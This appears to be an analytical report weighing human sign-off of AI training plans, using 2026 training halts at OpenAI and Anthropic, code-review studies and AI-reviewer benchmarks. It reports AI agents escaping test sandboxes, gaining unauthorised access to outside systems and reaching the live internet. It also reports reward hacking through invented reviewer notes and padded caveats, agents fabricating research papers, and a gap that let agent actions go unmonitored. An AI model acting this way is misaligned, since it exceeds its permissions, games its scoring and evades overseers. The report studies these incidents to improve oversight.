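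## Training halts in 2026 that followed configuration errors

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed how long they had stopped parts of their training. Several halts followed configuration errors, meaning wrong settings in the systems where models are trained or tested, such as a network connection left open. A person could in principle inspect those settings before a run starts, so the lengths of the halts may help estimate L, the days lost to a missed flaw.

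| What stopped | When | How long | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its RL environments | From April | About a month | Flawed tasks and misconfigured training software |
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | After a July security incident | Two weeks | The incident, and concern about Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | At least ten days | The same |
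| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | After incidents it reported on 30 July | Several weeks | Internet access left open in another organisation's test environment |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A gap in network restrictions |

### OpenAI's pause in the summer

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had already seen agents using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the agents' activity had caused an outage in an internal service by 4 July, and staff opened a security incident the next day. They made repairs and let the tests resume without recognising the wider implications.

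OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed the two-week pause in RL training. The two main reasons OpenAI gave were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the incident.

The largest planned RL run was still on hold that day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether the run had begun before the hold. If it had not, the hold delayed the run but wasted none of its training.

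### Anthropic's halts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were in a test environment run by another organisation, where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

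Anthropic then paused its higher-risk RL environments (the tasks, tools and scoring programs used in RL) for unreleased models. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for better monitoring software. The faulty setting was in an outside test, so a reviewer who read only Anthropic's training plans would not have found it.

In February 2026, during the reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to score well for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

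By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that several misconfigurations in its training software had caused the error that Redwood Research criticised, the accidental scoring of models' written reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the training software. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

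### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet when it should have had only a stored copy of the web. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company blaming a gap in its network restrictions. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools.

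Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI counts the pause as 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts from the incident, so the other runs may have been paused for slightly less time.

No further halt appears in public reports up to 18 November. On that day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the pauses as part of a policy of pacing development. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

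### How the halts compare with a review

All of these halts lasted longer than the two-day review in the earlier example. The open internet connection supports sign-off most clearly, because a person could have checked that setting before the test began.

But review takes time on every run, and six two-day reviews take 12 days, which is longer than the September pause. If each missed flaw caused an 11-day delay and the other figures in the example stayed the same, the two-day review would take about 1.7 days more than it saved, on average. The half-day review considered for trial runs would save about as much time as it took.

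Network settings are a better target for review than those figures suggest, because many runs share them and staff can inspect them before any run is waiting, so the review itself would not delay a run. If each missed flaw loses 11 days, review would save about a third of a day on average, even if each false rejection still lost five days.

The February rollback is evidence for monitoring over review. Anthropic lost only three days of training, plus whatever time it took to correct the environments, because staff were watching the run and had a saved copy from before the behaviour appeared.

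The April freeze supports sign-off more strongly. Redwood Research guessed that a fairly reliable check for the exposed-reasoning error would take a couple of person-weeks, and Anthropic later spent about a month on repairs that included safeguards against it. But Anthropic also had other reasons for the repairs, and it describes a freeze on changes to environments, not a stop to training.

Flawed environments could also cause a larger loss than any of these halts. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that its checks had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the model was willing to take harmful actions to achieve high scores. A developer that discovered such behaviour late in a real run might have to discard much more than three days of work. But the experiment concentrated flawed tasks that would normally be mixed with many sound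 ones, so it does not show how likely such behaviour is in a real run.

### Precaution and repair time

The published reports leave little doubt that the longer pauses were chosen as precautions. OpenAI made repairs and let testing continue after the outage in early July, but it stopped training on all its most capable models after the incident in September. The difference came largely from how seriously the company took each fault, so the length of a halt is a poor measure of how much the fault damaged a run.

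This makes the argument weaker for a developer that cares only about speed. Such a developer might have closed the gap in September, restarted the affected run and left the others alone. Finding the gap beforehand would then have saved little time.

A developer that has committed to stopping should count the halt as part of L, because preventing a fault also prevents the halt that would follow it. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, the most serious monitoring alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

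Both companies used their pauses to strengthen isolation and monitoring, so some of that time would have been necessary anyway. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in early April, months before it reported the July incidents, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

How much of the September pause was avoidable depends on what OpenAI would have done if a reviewer had found the gap. If staff had just closed it, the company might have avoided all 11 days of delay but would have left other weaknesses in place. If the discovery had led to the same programme of testing and repairs, most of the delay would have happened earlier. For example, if eight of the 11 days went on work that OpenAI needed to do anyway, L would be three. Neither company has published a breakdown that would settle this.

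### What the chips did during the pauses

OpenAI's reports show that smaller-scale training and testing continued during the summer pause of its largest run. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July incident, the company used a vast amount of computing power to have agents search its training systems for weaknesses.

But a pause is still disruptive even when other work continues. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many Astra jobs were still paused on 18 August. The new monitoring also requires ongoing computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Neither company said how many chips stood idle or how long its next model would be delayed.

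*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a forum commentary from September, points out that neither company stopped everything. Its writer thinks Claude Fable 5.1, released around the time Anthropic disclosed its pause, had probably finished training well before then. If so, the pause could delay a later model without affecting that release. The commentary also suggests that pausing RL was probably much more expensive than pausing the cybersecurity tests.

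### Whether anyone had already checked

A halt is evidence for adding a review only if nobody had already done an adequate one. For the outside test environment, Anthropic's account suggests that nobody had. The company says it had relied largely on the configuration being correct, and that the protections it had needed included a process for verifying that an environment is sealed. It now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

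Anthropic's own RL environments had been through more checks. Software checked all of them before and during training, and human reviewers decided what to do about those it flagged. In some cases the reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Requiring a second reviewer's approval would have helped only if that reviewer had judged the warnings better. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

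Axios reports that in July, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the evaluation, which was already running, did not need to stop, and that OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The staff were responding to a problem in progress, not approving a plan, but their decision shows that a person can examine a real warning and let the work continue.

Before the September incident, OpenAI had a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. The safety case depended on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. A reviewer who read the safety case without testing the network could easily have approved it.

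OpenAI has since extended the use of such documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), by November the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. If OpenAI recorded how long each approval took and which faults it prevented, it would have some of the data needed for the break-even calculation.

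### Whether a reviewer could have seen the faults

The open connection in the outside test environment was the easiest to find. The September gap was also a configuration error, but the safety case would not have revealed it, so a reviewer would have had to inspect the network settings or ask for a test. The July incident is a weaker example because the agents used a software flaw that was unknown at the time. But after discovering the outage, OpenAI also fixed a known weakness and secured login details that had been exposed, and a specialist could have looked for both problems in advance.

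In OpenAI's later tests, its agents again found both misconfigurations in services the company operated and previously unknown flaws in software written by others. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it affected security, but had not released a new version. A reviewer who checked that OpenAI was using the latest release would therefore have found nothing wrong.

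Outside reviewers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research also reported several new weaknesses after a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Skilled outsiders can therefore find serious faults in a developer's set-up, but these specialists were examining the systems themselves, and a person approving one training plan would have far less information.

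Anthropic's new rules for outside testers require the model to look for weaknesses in the environment's configuration and then try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access. Anthropic recommends doing this at length before an evaluation begins. A human reviewer would then save further time only by finding something the model missed or by insisting on a test that staff would otherwise have skipped.

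## What field studies show about human review

The halts of 2026 give some idea of the consequences of a missed fault, but little evidence of how many faults a reviewer finds or how long work waits for review. Software engineers have measured both for half a century. Their results provide rough values for h, the detection rate, and r, the days that review adds to the critical path. Most of this research predates AI-written code, and all of it concerns software changes, which differ from training plans in ways that affect both numbers.

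### Inspections before AI-written code

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Michael Fagan, 1976) describes a formal procedure that IBM had tried on its own software. Four people usually take part: a moderator (preferably from another project), the designer, the programmer and a tester. They study the material alone and then meet, and one of them explains the program in his own words, covering every branch at least once. The group records errors without discussing how to fix them. The moderator later checks that each error has been fixed.

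Fagan's best-known result comes from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections found 82% of the errors detected during development and the first six months of use. Testing found the other 18%, and users found none. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, while the company's estimating software had predicted 62.

That was one small program, and Fagan warned that such results did not represent every situation. The 82% also can't be used as h, because h covers only flaws that automated checks miss, and the inspections came before the tests.

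A second study, at IBM, measured the time saved by inspections at three stages of development. Inspecting the design saved a net 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines of code, and inspecting the code before testing saved another 51. A third inspection, after the first round of tests, took 20 hours more than it saved, presumably because the tests had already removed many of the errors that the reviewers could have found.

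Detection rates varied widely in later studies. Boehm and Basili's 2001 list of findings on software defects gives a range of 31% to 93% for peer review, with a median of about 60%. In the earlier break-even example, a two-day review would lose about 0.4 days at the bottom of that range and save about 1.4 days at the median. These detection rates are again shares of all defects, so h could be much lower.

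Most companies have since replaced formal inspections with a lighter kind of review, in which one or two colleagues read a proposed change on screen. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied this in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that parts of the software with low review coverage had up to two additional defects after release, and parts with low reviewer participation had up to five. A change can count as reviewed when nobody has examined it closely, which may be why low participation was linked to more defects than low coverage. The study was observational, though, and the poorly reviewed parts may have had other problems too.

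*Code reviews do not find bugs*, a 2015 paper by Microsoft researchers, argues that reviews often miss the functional problems that should block a change.

### How long people wait for a review

Fagan put one inspection of systems software at 90 to 100 person-hours, or about three working days for each of the four people. If the inspection delayed a training run by all three days, the reviewers in the break-even example would have to find 54% of the remaining fatal flaws to save any time, compared with 37% for the two-day review.

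Lighter reviews are much faster. Sadowski and colleagues (2018) reported that the median code review at Google took less than four hours from start to finish. At three Microsoft projects measured earlier, the medians were roughly 15 to 20 hours. Most of these code changes were small, and the reviewers did not have to judge months of experimental results. But the difference between the two companies suggests that much of the time is spent waiting.

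### Approval by outside boards

The best-known evidence against heavy sign-off comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Forsgren, Humble and Kim summarised its early results in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. Teams that needed a manager or board outside the team to approve changes delivered software more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure, and their share of failed changes was no lower. Teams that relied on peer review, or had no approval process at all, performed better.

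The three researchers concluded that outside approval was worse than none, but a survey correlation cannot establish that. A company may have set up a board because its systems kept failing, or because it worked in a regulated industry where everything took longer. The same people also described both the approval process and the team's performance, so frustration with one could have affected their answers about the other. Still, if boards were catching many serious mistakes and the companies were otherwise alike, companies with boards should have reported fewer failures, and they did not.

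The surveys mostly covered frequent changes that a team could reverse quickly. A missed flaw in such a change wastes little time, so the break-even formula also predicts that a slow review would not be worthwhile. The more useful warning for large training runs is that a review board that meets occasionally and does not read the code causes long delays and has a low detection rate.

### Whether late fixes cost more

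The case for early review has long rested on the belief that mistakes cost far more to fix later. Fagan estimated that correcting errors early was 10 to 100 times cheaper. *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, a guide for programmers, gives similar figures from industry. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, collected evidence for and against this belief.

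| Where | Comparison | Cost of the late fix relative to the early one |
|---|---|---|
| A large German company | Found in testing or by a customer, instead of by inspection | 14.5 times; 68 times |
| IBM | Found after release instead of during design | 45 times |
| Toshiba, large projects | Found after delivery instead of early | 137 times |
| IBM, large projects | Found after delivery instead of early | 117 times |
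| NASA's Johnson Space Center, non-critical defects | Late in the project instead of early | 1.25 times (1.5 hours against 1.2) |

Menzies and colleagues examined the belief that software issues take more effort to resolve the later they are addressed. They traced nearly every citation of it to a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm and related work, which drew on projects from the 1970s. In many cases, including the Toshiba and IBM figures, nobody can now examine the original data. They then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in effort when issues were resolved later.

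The researchers counted an issue as much harder to fix late only if the effort to fix it exceeded the total for all the earlier phases, so a moderate increase would not have qualified. All the projects used the same development method, the Team Software Process, which came from the employer of two of the researchers. They argue that the method mainly records what teams do and could not have removed such a large effect. Better tools are another possible explanation for its absence, since programmers can now change old code much more easily than they could in the 1970s.

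This finding weakens the case for inspecting ordinary software but matters less for large training runs. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of correction, which L excludes. A programmer might fix a faulty data filter in ten minutes either before the run or six weeks into it, but after six weeks the developer may also have to repeat the training.

Chip manufacturing may be a better comparison for model training than software development. Fagan, who began his career in hardware, later recalled that when engineers found an error in a finished chip, they had to scrap the pieces, correct the design and produce the whole batch again. A flaw found after a model has been trained can likewise mean discarding the model and repeating the training run. Fagan's estimate that fixing an error late takes 10 to 100 times as much work counted only programmers' time, not machine time, which would be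 the main loss in a spoiled training run.

### A company that doubled its output with AI

The newest field evidence on review when AI writes most of the code comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

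| Measure | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that received an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Time within which 90% of the commented changes were finished | 63 hours | 73 hours, after a peak of 114 |

The company's pull requests roughly tripled in number, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Together with the shares in the table, these figures imply that the number of pull requests merged or closed without human review grew about ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

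Each person therefore seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the company kept up by letting more work bypass it. The times in the last row run from a developer's first saved change to the merge, so they include programming as well as waiting. Even so, they rose sharply while reviewers were overloaded and fell after a smaller share of changes went through careful review, though they never returned to the earlier level.

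Despite this, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers merged a similar share of pull requests as before (91% at first and 85% later), and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. This could mean that the missing reviews would have caught few serious mistakes, or that automated review caught them instead. The measures may also have been too crude to show a drop, because lenient reviewing raises the merge rate and neither measure captures flaws that nobody has noticed. He and colleagues had no records of incidents or defects, and they warn that both measures are weak evidence about quality.

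Conditions at the company also favored large gains. It paid for unlimited AI use and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper limit on what other companies could expect. They also could not assign AI tools at random. They more cautiously estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46% and that other changes at the company account for the rest of the doubling.

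### Thinner review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues found a related pattern in public AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. In the later period, people reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, much the same as in early 2024. For 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the share reviewed by people fell from about half to below 30%.

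Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume and did not check whether the accounts used AI. Part of the fall came from new projects joining the sample. Among projects active throughout, the rate for these accounts was about 40%.

Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines whether or not AI use was detected. By June 2026, the rate was 46% of its early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for changes with it. Some of the decline may reflect longer code, because the line count included automatically generated files. The group without detected AI use probably also contained a good deal of AI-written code, since many tools leave no trace. The review rate held steady at 80%, so a manager who tracked only that figure would have missed the decline in comments.

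*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together were closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers' work usually gets more attention.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, pull requests from all five agents it examined were merged faster on average than those written by people. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer. People may give agents simpler and better-defined work in open-source projects, which may explain the difference. AI-written changes received about 9% more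 comments at the company, and those from four of the five agents received more comments than human-written ones in open source.

### How approval becomes nominal

Volume is the simplest reason a reviewer might approve work without examining it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who are promoted get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

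Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if their workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years when the load grows 30% a year. Pull requests tripled in about a year at the company that He and colleagues studied. At that pace, doubling the reviewers would delay overload by about eight months. However, Naito's argument is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit, whereas an AI developer decides how many agents it runs and can limit how many plans they send for approval.

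Even reviewers with plenty of time can show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and check it less than they should. Naito notes that people check less when errors are rare, and then miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain. AI explanations have often failed to correct this.

The break-even formula treats the share of flawed plans and the detection rate as separate, but the bias links them. Suppose better agents halve the share of flawed plans, from 10% to 5%. If reviewers still caught 50% of the flaws, a review would prevent an average loss of 1.5 days instead of three. If they became less watchful and caught only 40%, it would prevent an average loss of 1.2 days. Sign-off could therefore stop saving time sooner than it would if only the error rate fell.

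Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge what they are approving. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

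Approval is also a formality if a rejection cannot stop the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate, which controls whether the work can run. For a training run, the software that assigns chips could be set not to start the job until the reviewer has approved it.

### How comprehension audits work

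Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Independent auditors choose a substantial contribution, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe. They study the code and results, then question the staff responsible, at short notice, for up to about 90 minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

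At least one person must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the decisions behind it. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field generally understands. If the staff can't give these explanations, the developer must pause work on the contribution, and any release that depends on it, until they can show that they understand it.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team fluently describes its system for comparing training experiments, and every change to the code has passed routine review. An auditor then exposes an error that the reviewers missed. The auditor asks what happens when an experiment stops early, and the team leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished experiment could win.

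The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share p of contributions would fail, and the auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions deserved to fail, 17 audits would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure. If only 5% deserved to fail, 17 audits would have a 58% chance, and the developer would need 90 to reach 99%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the auditors recognise every one. If the auditors recognised only half, 17 audits would have about a 90% chance of finding a failure when a quarter of contributions deserved to fail.

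These figures apply to detecting a general problem at a developer. Seventeen audits would leave most contributions unexamined, so they could not replace review of a particular training plan. The audits also test understanding rather than correctness. In a second invented case, a team passes because an engineer can explain how he handled a strange test result, even though his reasoning was flawed.

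Audits might still improve sign-off indirectly. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Reviewers who knew an auditor might question them could become more careful with every plan, though only the audited plans would take extra time.

No developer appears to have tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the developer's. The estimate excludes the time needed to train the auditors and give them access.

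### From code changes to training plans

Some practical lessons should apply directly to reviewing AI research. Fagan found that inspectors become less effective at finding errors after about two hours, and recommended no more than two two-hour sessions a day. At his rate of 150 lines an hour for systems software, a team could inspect about 1,200 lines in two days, not counting preparation. The average developer in the study by He and colleagues changed about 12,500 lines in April 2026 alone. Someone with two days to review a large training run could therefore read only a small part of the code, and would have to concentrate on changes since the last successful run and on settings that could ruin this one.

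Fagan required a full reinspection if corrections had changed more than 5% of the material. Developers could set a similar threshold for when a changed plan needs new approval. They could also record how many plans drew a substantive objection, because the approval rate is weak evidence of how closely anyone looked.

The detection rates are harder to apply to AI research. Fagan's reviewers looked for code that would malfunction or depart from its specification. Some parts of a training plan can be checked in much the same way, including network permissions, number formats, data filters and settings for saving copies of the model. For these parts, the software studies give a reasonable idea of what a careful reader can find, although automated checks may find many of the same faults first.

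Reviewers have to predict the outcome of an experiment when they judge which mixture of data will produce the best model, or whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one, because there is no specification to check against. Half a century of research on code review has not measured how well people make such predictions.

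## What automated checks and trial runs catch without a sign-off

A trial run can show some of the results that a reviewer of a training plan would otherwise have to predict, and software can check the code in minutes. The break-even formula credits the reviewer only with catching fatal flaws that these checks miss.

### Trial runs

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about how much faster AI research would go if AI did all of it. According to the interviews, bugs waste little time in large experiments because teams often run the experiments at a smaller scale first and remove most of the bugs there.

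The five also estimated how much faster experiments would finish if none ever had bugs. Their answers ranged from 5% faster to five times as fast, which implies that bugs take up about 5% to 80% of experiment time. Part of the gap may come from what counts as a bug, since a broad definition includes running an experiment and then realising that it was designed to answer the wrong question. One researcher thought that avoiding subtle mistakes of this kind would bring a significant gain.

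The interviewers found these five people through their own professional contacts, and the interviews took place before agents wrote most of the code. But if the five are right about large runs, whether sign-off is worthwhile could depend on how many flaws trial runs expose. Suppose 30% of plans initially contain a fatal flaw. If trial runs expose 70% of these flaws and staff fix them, 9% of plans still contain one when they reach the reviewer, and the two-day review in the earlier example saves time. If trial runs expose 80%, the share falls to 6%, which is below the 7.4% break-even point, so the review takes more time than it saves.

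Some flaws pass because they are too rare to appear in a short test. A fault that occurs on average once every million chip-hours would have only about a 2% chance of appearing in a two-day trial run on 500 chips (24,000 chip-hours). In a 60-day run on 50,000 chips (72 million chip-hours), it would appear about 72 times. Other flaws, like the suspected rounding error in GPT-4, appear only at full scale. Reviewers would miss many of these flaws too.

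A human reviewer can add more when the trial run repeats a mistake in the plan. If test questions have leaked into the training data, the leak will raise the small model's score in the trial just as it would raise the large model's, and the trial will seem to confirm the plan. A reviewer who asked where the test questions came from might notice the problem.

Trial runs can also lead a developer to reject sound ideas. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A developer that required every change to succeed on a very small model could have abandoned the method.

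### AI reviewers of research

AI reviewers can look for measurement mistakes, but they need more than the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested an AI reviewer on projects from two research agents, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. They looked for four flaws: poorly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and results selected after the fact.

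For each flaw, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The agents rarely or never made some of these mistakes, so the researchers inserted those by hand. The AI reviewer judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the agent's logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
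| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Guessing would have been right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. Liu and colleagues give the figures from the version published in 2026 as 53.7% and 81.5%. A person who reads only an agent's summary of its trial results may be in much the same position as the AI reviewer that saw only the paper.

The false alarms would also create extra work. If 100 of 1,000 plans were flawed, a reviewer with the rates in the right-hand column would flag about 78 flawed plans and 270 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of the warnings would be wrong. The false-alarm rate was highest, at 42%, for a poor choice of benchmark, which is arguably the flaw that takes the most judgement to recognise. The AI reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models would probably do better.

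AI reviewers are also vulnerable to work designed to fool them. In *BadScientist* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested this with agents that wrote papers about experiments they had never run. The reviewers were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, with acceptance thresholds based on data from a real conference. The paper reports acceptance rates of up to 82% for the fabricated papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity and still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

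These were adversarial tests of models that are now old, so 82% is not an estimate of how often AI reviewers would approve a bad training plan. The reviewers that noticed a problem and accepted the paper anyway are more relevant to sign-off because, like the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they did not act on a serious flaw that a review had found.

### AI code review in 2026

AI code review improved quickly during 2026, though the results depend heavily on the test. In March, *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) reported that eight leading models found only 15% to 31% of the issues that people had raised in 350 pull requests. All eight did worse when given more of the surrounding code. But human comments include matters of taste, so a model can score badly on such a test without missing a bug.

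*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used only bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Its main test has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the change was merged in half of the tasks, and people found it only after the merge in the rest. The table shows how often the bug was among the agent's first five comments.

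| Model | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people missed until later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The best result, averaged over both groups, rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in about five months. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Agents did better on severe bugs but worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines.

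Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from one large company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. An AI developer's training code may pose the same problem, because much of what a reviewer needs to know is elsewhere in a large private system.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with the best agents finding about a third of 174 known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A manager who asked only whether the comments were useful would therefore have learned little about how many bugs the tool found.

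The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* had all reached the projects' shared code before anyone reported them, and its agents ran on older models. GPT-5-mini, which both studies tested, found about a third of such bugs in each.

Neither study measured how many false alarms would delay a sound training plan. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The other comments could have identified more real bugs or wasted the developer's time.

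### When two reviewers miss the same flaws

A human review adds less if the person tends to miss the same flaws as the software. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 fatal flaws and a person working alone would catch 50. If their misses are independent, about 10 flaws get past both (100 × 0.2 × 0.5). If the person's 50 are all among the AI's 80, 20 get through.

Errors are correlated when two reviewers miss the same flaws more often than they would by chance. Opus 5's errors were moderately correlated with people's. It missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of those that people had missed. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with about 86% if their misses were independent.

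The value of a sign-off depends mainly on how many of the agent's misses a person would catch. People caught half of all the bugs in this sample but only about 36% of those that Opus 5 missed, which is close to the break-even rate for the two-day review in the earlier example. This is only a rough guide, because the tasks were code changes and the data excludes bugs that nobody has found yet.

A good AI reviewer also leaves fewer flaws for the human reviewer to find. If the AI caught 80% of fatal flaws, the two-day human review would save time only when more than a third of plans had a fatal flaw before the AI review, even if the AI and the human missed flaws independently. If the human review took place entirely while other work was running, it would save time even if only about 4% of plans had a fatal flaw.

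People and AI reviewers may achieve less together than their separate results suggest. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention, and they found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Having the person finish their review before seeing the AI's comments could keep the two reviews more independent.

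A second AI reviewer would be faster than a person, but AI models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among more accurate models and among models from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and combining them brought only small gains. So a person who caught 36% of the flaws the first AI reviewer missed could be more useful than a second model that caught 80% of all flaws but only a quarter of the ones the first missed.

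### Tasks with a numerical score

When a single number measures success, a developer may be able to test ideas without anyone's approval. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in 2026 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

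The score compares the trained model with its weak teacher and with the same strong model trained on correct answers:

Score = (trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher were right 60% of the time and training on correct answers gave 80% accuracy, a model that reached 70% would score 0.5.

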